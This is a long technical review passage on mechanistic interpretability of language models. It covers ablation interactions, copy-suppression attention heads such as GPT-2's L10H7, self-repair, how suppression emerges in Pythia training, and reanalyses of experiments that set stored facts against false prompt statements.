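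Redundancy also produces a negative interaction. GPT-2 has backup name movers, which matter more when the main ones are missing. On one sentence form, removing the main name movers lowered the margin by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, but removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than the sum of the separate effects. Removing each component on its own distinguishes backup from suppression, because removing a backup hurts the answer while removing a suppressor helps it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a similar excess for eleven main and backup heads, with a loss of 1.30 logits when they were removed together, compared with 0.67 for the sum of the single removals. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Such a control is useful because normalisation alone can make the effects of ablations depend on one another.

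It is also possible to look for interactions without choosing a partner. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat everything that bypasses a component as the second factor. Let $Y(a)$ be the output on the original prompt $a$ and $Y(a')$ the output on a counterfactual prompt $a'$, and let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output when component $M$ alone takes its value from $a'$. Then

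$$I = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

In practice, the interaction is the difference between the results of two common experiments. "Noising" inserts the counterfactual value into the original run and measures the damage, while "denoising" inserts the original value into the counterfactual run and measures the recovery. For head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, noising gave an effect of 0.294 and denoising gave 2.575, so the interaction was −2.281. As with C in the invented example, removing the head reduces the output by much less than the head writes. The calculation does not show whether the difference comes from suppressors, backups or normalisation, so the researcher still has to ablate pairs of components.

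Ablation experiments showed that the role of a "negative" head depends on the other heads in the model. Head 7 of layer 10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered the correct answer's margin by 1.25 in the intact model. It lowered the margin by 0.62 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated one S-inhibition head, and raised it by 0.27 after they ablated the name movers.

They also prove that the interaction equals

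$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the component's output changes between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is how far everything that bypasses it changes, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the computation that follows. If later layers merely added things up, the curvature and the interaction would be zero. The interaction also shrinks if the two prompts are nearly alike. When the counterfactual merely swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. When it used names that did not repeat, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A gentle counterfactual can therefore make an interacting circuit look additive.

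There is less evidence from larger models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured the joint effect of one head and one MLP in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that it differed from the sum of their separate effects in three test cases. The pairs were arbitrary, so this shows that interactions occur outside GPT-2 but not how common suppression is.

Whether components appear to interact also depends on what counts as a component. Erramilli tested small transformers compiled from known programs, one of which detects "A followed by B". An additive model predicts the output perfectly if the list of components includes an "A then B" detector. If the list includes only "the previous token was A" and "the current token is B", the additive model explains about half the variance, and the rest is interaction. The computation is the same in both cases, so two studies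 that disagree about whether heads interact may simply have divided the model up differently.

### Zero or average?

The values used to replace a component's output in an ablation can reverse the conclusion. Removing the name movers lowered the margin for "Bob" by 0.304 when their outputs were replaced with averages, but raised it by about 0.115 when they were replaced with zeros, judging by Erramilli's figures. A researcher who ran only the first ablation would conclude that the name movers support "Bob", while one who ran only the second would conclude that they slightly oppose it. The interaction changed less, from −1.830 with averages to −1.681 with zeros, so the claim of suppression is safer here than the claim about what the name movers do by themselves.

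In one of the compiled programs, zero ablation created a state that the model never enters. The program represented "true" and "false" with separate coordinates, one of which was always on. Setting both to zero made the program's final step predict worse than a constant guess. The invalid state caused this result, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the two coordinates had been suppressing a harmful mechanism.

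The choice of replacement values affects the size of the circuits that researchers find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated search on indirect object identification with two kinds of replacement. The circuits averaged 353 connections when removed connections carried values from a counterfactual prompt, and 2,195 when they carried zeros.

### Many circuits for one task

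Most of these methods begin with a circuit that someone has already found, but it may be one of several that can do the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 while penalising any overlap with circuits they had found before. Two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time when everything else in the model was set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. Only 11 connections appeared in all of the 20 circuits compared, whose accuracy averaged above 99%.

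The mechanisms that the paper describes as competing all push the output toward the same name. They compete only as explanations, so finding several of them is not evidence of inhibition.

The smallest circuit had three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output, and it was right 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, that head is a negative name mover that works against the correct answer, "Bob". The small circuit probably succeeds because the head, with no input to its queries and keys, attends about equally to every position. "Alice" occurs twice in the prompt, so a head that pushes down whatever names it reads will push "Alice" down further than "Bob". A head labelled a suppressor can therefore be doing the same operation in the small circuit and the intact model, and whether it helps or hurts the answer depends on which other components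 are active.

Circuits that share few connections may also perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but those found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others. A core shared by the circuits for most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

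To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. The two circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure. The method can therefore separate copying from recall when a model uses different components for them, which is useful for studying prompts that contradict stored facts. Low overlap between two circuits is not enough to show that they function differently.

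The opposite mistake is to treat one circuit as one mechanism. Researchers usually call a circuit $C$ faithful if it preserves most of the full model's behaviour, on a scale such as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mixture of sums and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. Yet a circuit found on the sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on the sums. Just 28% of the mixed circuit's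 connections belonged to both of the separate circuits.

Even within a single task, a model can use different mechanisms for different prompts. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs, while 86 pairs transferred in one direction and 7 in neither. Two components of a supposedly single circuit may therefore be active on different prompts and so unable to inhibit each other. A study that reports only averages will also miss an interaction that is −3 on half the prompts and +3 on the rest, because the average is 0.

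### The minimum for a claim of suppression

To claim that S suppresses C, a researcher should at least report all four values of $f$, as logit differences on the same prompts, because a negative contribution or a single ablation is equally consistent with plain opposition. The interaction should keep its sign when components are replaced with average or counterfactual values instead of zeros, and it should be larger than the interaction random components of similar size produce. Removing S should also help the output that C supports, or the interaction may reflect redundancy. The researcher then needs to measure C's activity with and without S to see whether S lowers it or cancels what C wrote. Patching the path between them is also necessary to show that the effect does not arise elsewhere. The result should hold on individual prompts, not just on average, and on new wordings. For mutual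 suppression, the researcher has to measure each mechanism's activity with the other removed and find a path in each direction, even if the interaction at the output is zero.

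## Attention heads whose weights suppress copying

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across the negative name movers while studying how the smallest GPT-2 completes the Alice and Bob prompt correctly. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they tested the model on about 100,000 similar sentences, in which one name occurs twice and the other is the answer. The correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The researchers traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "Alice" has already occurred and pass this on to the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers to "Bob".

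When Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits, they found that disrupting head 7 of layer 10 or head 10 of layer 11 (counting from zero) made the model more confident in the right answer. Both heads attend to names, as name movers do, but lower the scores of whatever they attend to. To test this, the team passed the vector for a name through each head's output weights, as if the head had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. For the name movers, it was more than 95% of the time. For the other two heads, it was 98% of the time after the team reversed the sign of the weights, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model "hedge", because training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

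Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported a similar oddity in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Induction heads complete repeated patterns. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, then at the next "Mrs" an induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few other heads attended to the right earlier token but lowered its logit. They listed these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads among their unexplained curiosities.

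### What head L10H7 does

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, took one of the two odd heads, head 7 of layer 10 or L10H7, and studied it on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They explain its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that a token already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they favour a second "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
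3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so "war" becomes more likely.

In the web text, L10H7 lowered the logit for repeating "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords", and for repeating "Beijing" where it was "Northeastern". McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 improved most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the repeated token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most.

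To cancel a copy, L10H7 has to respond to the prediction and lower the logit of the same token. These two requirements correspond to two separate parts of an attention head's weights. The query and key matrices, combined as $W_{QK}$, determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices, combined as $W_{OV}$, determine what it writes. McDougall and colleagues multiplied each by the matrices that connect it to the vocabulary:

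$$M_{QK} = W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E) \qquad M_{OV} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into starting vectors, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. $M_{QK}$ and $M_{OV}$ each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry of $M_{QK}$ gives the attention score for one token when the model is predicting another, and an entry of $M_{OV}$ gives the amount the head adds to one token's logit when it attends only to another. If L10H7 suppresses copying, the largest values in $M_{QK}$ and the most negative values in $M_{OV}$ should be on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

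Both predictions held for most of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For 95.72% of tokens, predicting the token gave that same token a higher attention score than any other. For 84.70%, attending to the token placed it among the ten tokens the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "that". The suppression expected from the output weights also appeared on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most lowered 78.24% of the time.

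GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so L10H7 might only have been matching each token with itself. To check, the researchers replaced the predicted token in the query with the model's representation of the current token. The match was much weaker, which suggests that L10H7 responds to predictions and not just to repeated tokens.

A head's output weights alone cannot show that it suppresses copying. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) examined the output weights of every head in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They tested 20 relations between words, such as a country and its capital, and also looked for heads that lower the related word. Among the heads that matched any relation, 20% to 36% lowered the related word for at least one. But a head that lowers "Paris" whenever it attends to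 "France" might do so whether or not the model is about to predict "Paris". That would be opposition, and showing suppression would require the attention weights or an experiment. The evidence for L10H7 is stronger because it covers both what the head attends to and what it outputs.

### How much of the head this explains

Weights show what a head would do with idealised inputs, one token at a time. To test the account on real text, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything in L10H7 that copy suppression did not require. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the logit of each attended token, and only the attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

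$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}}$$

The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect, and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions on which the head mattered most. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is in the head's output. Some of it is probably the suppression of related words. After "prisons", for example, L10H7 also suppresses "prison".

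The figure of 76.9% depends on the measure. The reduced head kept 82% of L10H7's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of its effect as measured by the absolute change in loss. Similar restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as L10H7.

The account of the head's attention is also incomplete. When the researchers computed attention using only the residual-stream direction that represents the predicted token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and adjusting the scores token by token raised this to 61%. Something else in the stream also influences where the head attends, but they could not identify it. Copy suppression is still the best description of what L10H7 mostly does, but the simple account based on its weights is idealised.

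### Why suppressing copies lowers the loss

A head that works against correct answers can still improve a model's predictions on average. Suppose that, without the head, the model gives a copied token a probability $p$, that the token really comes next in a fraction $q$ of such cases, and that the head lowers its logit by $\delta$. The average change in loss is then

$$\Delta L = q\,\delta + \ln\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{-\delta}\right)$$

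The first term is the increase in loss when the copy was right, and the second is the decrease from moving probability to other tokens. For a small $\delta$ the sum is roughly $(q - p)\,\delta$, so the head helps when the model overestimates the probability of copied tokens. If the model gives "love" a probability of 60% and the head lowers its logit by 1, the average loss falls as long as "love" comes next less than about 48% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, the loss rises by 0.52 when "love" comes next and falls by 0.48 when it doesn't, for an average improvement of about 0.08.

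This explains why L10H7 could look harmful in the Alice and Bob prompt, where the copied name is nearly always right. On web text, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 worsened almost as many predictions as it improved. Most heads made the model more overconfident, while L10H7 made it less so. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect and not the reason such heads form.

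L10H7 responds to a particular word and a few of its variants, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and lowers that word's score whatever the text is about. Training to predict text is enough to explain this behaviour without assuming that the head has a goal.

### Why ablated models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5% when they ablated all the name movers at once. Eight backup name movers had taken over the role. They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might encourage it to develop backups.

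Copy suppression explains some of this self-repair without any backup components. After the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Bob" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. To check the connection, they replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences about unrelated people. The negative heads normally attend more to the correct name than to the repeated one. After the replacement, this difference in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for the other negative head.

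The backup heads respond in the opposite way. The weights connecting them to the name movers make them attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more. In both cases the influence runs only from the name movers to later heads, so this is not mutual suppression.

The negative head in layer 11 suppresses a repeated word less when L10H7 has already lowered that word's logit. If L10H7 is ablated, the layer 11 head suppresses the word more, so an experimenter who ablates only L10H7 will underestimate its effect.

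McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair on a larger scale while studying how models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Late MLP layers also lowered the logit of whichever token the model currently ranked highest. When a layer that supports that token is ablated, these MLPs lower its logit less, which offsets part of the loss. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues guessed was the cause, cannot be the whole explanation.

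Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair by ablating one head at a time on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B and other models, they found it for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Besides the rescaling by the final normalisation, some of the repair comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote. When the ablation removes what those neurons would have erased, they stop erasing. Copy suppression works the same way, but the neurons involved here differ between prompts. The 39% figure therefore describes one task in one small model, and these results give little reason to expect a similar share elsewhere.

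Self-repair is visible only after an ablation, but the cancellation behind it also happens in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions have the same magnitude, the second removes about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

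A negative similarity could mean only that two layers push in opposite directions. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match, which is evidence that it suppresses the contribution by cancelling it. The corrections were most common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. The researchers suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit.

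This pattern is much more common than copy suppression, but it was absent in GPT-2, so it does not explain L10H7. It also makes an isolated case of suppression less remarkable. If most layers routinely cancel part of each other's output, we learn little about whether two components represent anything like a preference from the fact that one cancels the other.

### The same operation can help the right answer

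Whether a suppressing head helps or hurts depends largely on where it attends. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the names task on GPT-2 Medium. They found a negative head that attended only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit. In the Alice and Bob prompt, it would lower the logit for "Alice" but not "Bob". This head contributed more to the correct answer than any other head.

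The researchers also tested prompts that list three objects with their colours and ask for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium used many of the same heads as in the names task, but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. Adjusting four heads so that the circuit worked more as it does in the names task raised accuracy to 93.7%. This suggests that suppressing the alternatives is a general way for this model to choose among items in a prompt, although both tasks only involve copying a word from the prompt.

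The unexplained heads in Olsson and colleagues' larger models may also suppress copying. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models on how strongly they suppressed names in the names task and, separately, the next token in repeated random sequences. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2 on each. The evidence outside GPT-2 is mostly behavioural, and copy suppression was weaker in the Pythia models.

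### How suppression develops during training

McDougall and colleagues suggested three reasons why suppressing heads might form. The heads might reduce overconfidence, or they might correct crude copying that other heads learn early. They might also offset a side effect of using one matrix for both reading and predicting tokens, which can make the current token seem likely to come next. The third reason cannot explain every case, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still show some copy suppression. To test the second, they proposed checking whether suppressing heads appear when copying does.

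Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined saved versions of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured how often each version preferred the correct name to the repeated one. Accuracy started near 50%, fell well below it within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and then recovered. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell as low as 31.7%, even though its general ability to predict text improved throughout. The dip also occurred in all nine additional training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

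At the low point, some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their averages from prompts without a repeated name, and the preference for the correct name improved in all three models. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which confirms that the heads were copying.

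The head that would later suppress the repeated name was barely active at this stage. In the smallest of the three models, it gave the second mention of that name less than 1% of its attention, and its direct effect on the name's logit was almost zero. This share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's fully trained weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

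| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the trained suppressing head | Share of the gap to the final model closed | Accuracy with the trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 41% | 81% |

The transplanted head worked with the early model's own activations, so much of the information it needed must already have been in the residual stream. The early model lacked a head that could use it. But the head was not solely responsible for the recovery, since accuracy was still between 78% and 99% when the researchers replaced its output in the fully trained models.

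Two GPT-2 training runs showed a similar order: sensitivity to the repeated name harmed predictions before the later suppressing heads had any effect. This order fits the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying but does not prove it. Suppression may reduce the loss only once there is a copy to suppress, or the training data may happen to teach copying first. Dahiya and Blondin say that separating these explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression. It is also unclear whether their heads respond to a predicted copy, as L10H7 does, or to the repetition itself.

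In shard theory, training on rewards forms values. The Pythia models were trained only to predict text, so neither their copying nor its suppression came from that kind of training.

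## Experiments that set stored facts against the prompt

GPT-2's two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also appeared in studies of how models respond to false statements in a prompt. The heads at first seemed to protect facts the model had learned, but later experiments showed that they suppress true statements too.

In each experiment, a researcher picks a fact stored in the model's weights (its parametric memory), puts a false version of it in the prompt, and has the model complete a sentence about the same subject. Parametric memory favours one token, and copying from the prompt favours another. The answer shows which influence was stronger, and the difference between the two tokens' logits shows by how much.

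These experiments work only if the model knows the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on six kinds of fact. Even without a false statement in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not say who wrote the books in the test. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no stored answer to compete with the prompt.

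### Capital cities

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others to make 62,992 prompts. Each prompt states a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asks for the country's capital. They let the model write a full sentence and checked whether it contained "Warsaw" or "London". Pythia-1.4B named the true capital in 43% of cases and the false one in 26%. Most of its other answers only repeated the country's name.

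Models gave the true capital more often when more of their training documents (210 million for the Pythia models) mentioned the country, and repeated the false capital less often when more documents mentioned that capital. Larger models also gave the true capital more often. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test, the trend with size held across their 31 models, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but the trend with the country's frequency was clear in only 17 of them and absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

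Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution on 200 prompts to find heads that consistently favoured one of the two answers. In Pythia-1.4B they chose a "memory head" (head 7 of layer 15) and an "in-context head" (in layer 19), and multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of true ones from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the memory head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of true capitals only to 50%.

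In the first of these results, the negative factor reverses the head's output instead of removing it, so the altered head makes "Warsaw" less likely. The change also affected how the model began its answers, and some of the effect may come from this new wording rather than from weaker recall. Before the change, 7,961 answers opened with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the false capital. Those opening words repeat the first sentence of the prompt, which makes "London" the obvious next word.

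The memory head's weights mostly favour geographical words, such as "Italian", "Naples" and "Brazil". Yu and colleagues also tried the same settings on CounterFact, a broader collection of facts paired with false alternatives, and the shares of true and false answers both fell. The head therefore seems to supply geographical answers, and there is little sign that it represents truth in general. Its output opposes the copied answer, but the experiment does not show that the head changes what the copying heads do.

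One head is also only a small part of how a model recalls a capital. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced the process in the smallest GPT-2 on prompts that contain nothing false. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, carry the country's name to the last position, and L9H8 already converts some countries into their capitals. A later MLP adds a vector that points toward the capital. If recall in Pythia works similarly, strengthening one head leaves most of the process unchanged. Yu and colleagues suspected this too, since other work had located stored facts mainly in the MLPs.

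### Two heads that seemed to favour facts

Ortu and colleagues used CounterFact to make 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The true and false answers are each a single token, so their probabilities can be compared in one next-token prediction. GPT-2 gave the false token a higher probability than the true one in 96% of the prompts.

The logits of both tokens rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end of the network. The false token began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and attention heads contributed more to its lead than MLPs did. A few heads accounted for most of this contribution, with two supplying 75% of the push toward the false token in layer 7 and another two supplying 65% in layer 9.

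On the other side, L10H7 supplied 33% of the attention heads' total contribution toward the true token, and L11H10 supplied 37%. Both heads favoured "Apple" mainly by suppressing "Google". They attended mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone" and lowered the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head in the network. They added less to the logit of "Apple" than the average for their layers.

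Lowering the false answer's logit produces the true answer only when the true answer already has the second-highest logit. Suppose the false answer, "Google", has a logit of 16 and the true answer, "Apple", has 15. If a head lowers "Google" by 2, "Apple" wins with its own logit unchanged. But if a third token had a logit of 15.5, that token would win instead.

The heads that favoured the false token included L10H0, which Lv and colleagues had found carrying country names during ordinary recall. This head probably moves whatever word it attends to, whether that word helps retrieve the stored answer or is the false answer itself. If so, recall and copying share components, which makes it harder to treat them as separate competing mechanisms.

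Ortu and colleagues next ablated the two suppressing heads, which cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false token by 5 instead raised the share to about 50%. They made this change after the softmax, so no other position lost attention. It affected only two of the 33,264 attention weights that GPT-2 computes for a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. The team described this as strengthening the model's factual recall.

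### The same heads act against true statements

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam reran these experiments in 2025, and both reproduced the main results. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) also applied the change to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. GPT-2 kept giving the false token with factors of up to 10, so the effect depends on which heads are changed.

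Those heads might selectively suppress answers that conflict with what the model has stored, or they might suppress anything the model is about to copy. Prompts with false statements cannot distinguish these explanations, because the copied token is always the false one. Campregher and colleagues therefore put the true answer into the first sentence, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". A head that targets falsehoods should have nothing to suppress here, so strengthening it should make little difference.

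The share of true answers fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the heads. In GPT-2 it was below 90% when they multiplied the attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. In Pythia-6.9B it was also below 70% at a factor of 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". If the heads' function were to protect stored facts, strengthening them would not change the model's answer from "Apple" to "the".

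This fits what McDougall and colleagues found in L10H7's weights. It also fits the Alice and Bob prompts, where the same two heads lower the correct name's score although the model has no stored fact about who received the book. The suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia likewise lower the scores of repeated names when no stored fact is involved. The apparent defence of memory was therefore largely a general suppression of copying. In the false-statement prompts, this suppression happens to favour the true answer because the experimenters made the text to be copied false.

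Strengthening an attention head fivefold or tenfold shows what it can do, not how much it normally does. At ordinary strength, the heads are too weak to stop GPT-2 from repeating a statement, whether true or false. The experiment does rule out the idea that the heads compare a statement with stored facts before suppressing it.

### Answers already in the question

Suppressing copying explains why the false token loses, but not why the true token replaces it. The two replications found that many prompts already contained the true answer, so the model could copy it. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contained the answer in 6,229 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. For example, a prompt might state that another company makes the Honda Aviator, then ask who makes it. The experimenters strengthened attention only to the false token's position, so the intervention did not suppress copying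 of "Honda" in the same way.

At a factor of 10, which produced the most true answers for GPT-2, the model gave the true answer in 53% of prompts overall. The rate was 71% when the prompt's subject contained the true answer and 23% when it did not. In 45% of the latter prompts, the model gave neither answer. Many of the answers that looked like recall may therefore have been copied from elsewhere in the prompt.

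Dotsinski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting the prompts into subject areas. More than half of them were about vehicles or computers, where product names usually begin with the maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". When the researchers strengthened the two heads fivefold, GPT-2 gave more true answers than false ones in these two areas and in telecommunications. It still mostly gave the false answer in every other area.

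Another of the original findings has the same problem. Ortu and colleagues had reported that GPT-2's early layers hold the true answer at the position of the subject, which suggested that the model looks up facts there. Dotsinski and colleagues found no strong signal for the true answer at that position in prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject seldom contains the answer.

The way the prompts were chosen probably made the problem worse. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only prompts that a model completes correctly when no false statement comes first. GPT-2 is small and stores few facts, but it can complete a sentence about the Honda Aviator by repeating "Honda", so this filter favours prompts that need no recall. In the set for Pythia-6.9B, which stores more facts, only 2,855 of the 10,000 subjects contained the answer.

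The filter also had not worked as described. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true token was the top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts, and for 9,137 of the Pythia prompts. They built a corrected set of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2, and the main result held. Among cases where the model gave one of the two expected tokens, strengthening the two heads raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

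### How much the wording matters

In the original prompts, the second sentence repeats the first verbatim up to the answer, which is close to ideal for the induction heads that complete repeated patterns. To see how much the repetition affected the answers, Campregher and colleagues reworded the sentences without changing any heads. With "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the share of true answers rose from 4% to 22%. When both sentences took the longer form "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by", the share fell to 0.1%.

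Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 then gave the true answer about half the time, so rewording the prompt did roughly as much as strengthening the two heads. Combining the two changes shows most clearly what the heads do:

| GPT-2 prompts | Attention of the two heads | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
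| Repeated sentence (6,098 prompts) | Normal | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by 5 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question (4,329 prompts) | Normal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question | Multiplied by 5 | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The zeros appear because the researchers kept only prompts on which the unaltered model gave one of the two answers. In the question prompts, strengthening the heads removed 1,996 false answers but increased true answers by only 593. On the other 1,403 prompts, the model produced a third token. The 94% success rate that Dotsinski and colleagues report for this case excludes those third tokens. A method that strengthened recall should have turned more of the lost false answers into true ones.

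The opening word also mattered. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer half the time after "Validate" and 31% of the time after "Review", again counting only the two expected answers.

Newer models are at least as sensitive to wording as older ones, but the same change in wording can have the opposite effect. In Fouilhé and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when asked in Yu and colleagues' question format. It gave the true capital 71% of the time when the prompt ended with a plain repetition, "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time when the ending began with "Of course". Changing the repeated sentence to a question had made GPT-2 more likely to give the true answer, but it made Qwen3-14B more likely to give the false one. A claim that a model favours its stored facts or the prompt therefore needs evidence from more than one wording.

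Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. The share of false answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell in several Qwen3 and Ministral models. No simple account of competition between memory and copying predicts both results.

### What survives

There is good evidence that some of GPT-2's heads oppose each other. On a single prompt, some heads raise the false token's score and others lower it, and changing the strength of two heads can change the answer. These findings held after Dotsinski and colleagues corrected the prompts, and under most of the sentence forms that Campregher and colleagues tried.

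There is also good reason to think that one side suppresses the other, but the evidence is mainly the earlier finding that L10H7 responds to what other heads have copied. A researcher could test this on the factual prompts by ablating the copying heads and the suppressing heads separately and together. None of the strong copying heads is in a later layer than the suppressing heads, so the suppressing heads can only cancel the copying heads' output, as with the name movers.

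The experiments identify an interaction between heads that copy and heads that cancel copies, neither of which serves as memory. They do not identify a path by which a stored fact inhibits copying or copying inhibits recall, so they do not show that memory and context suppress each other.

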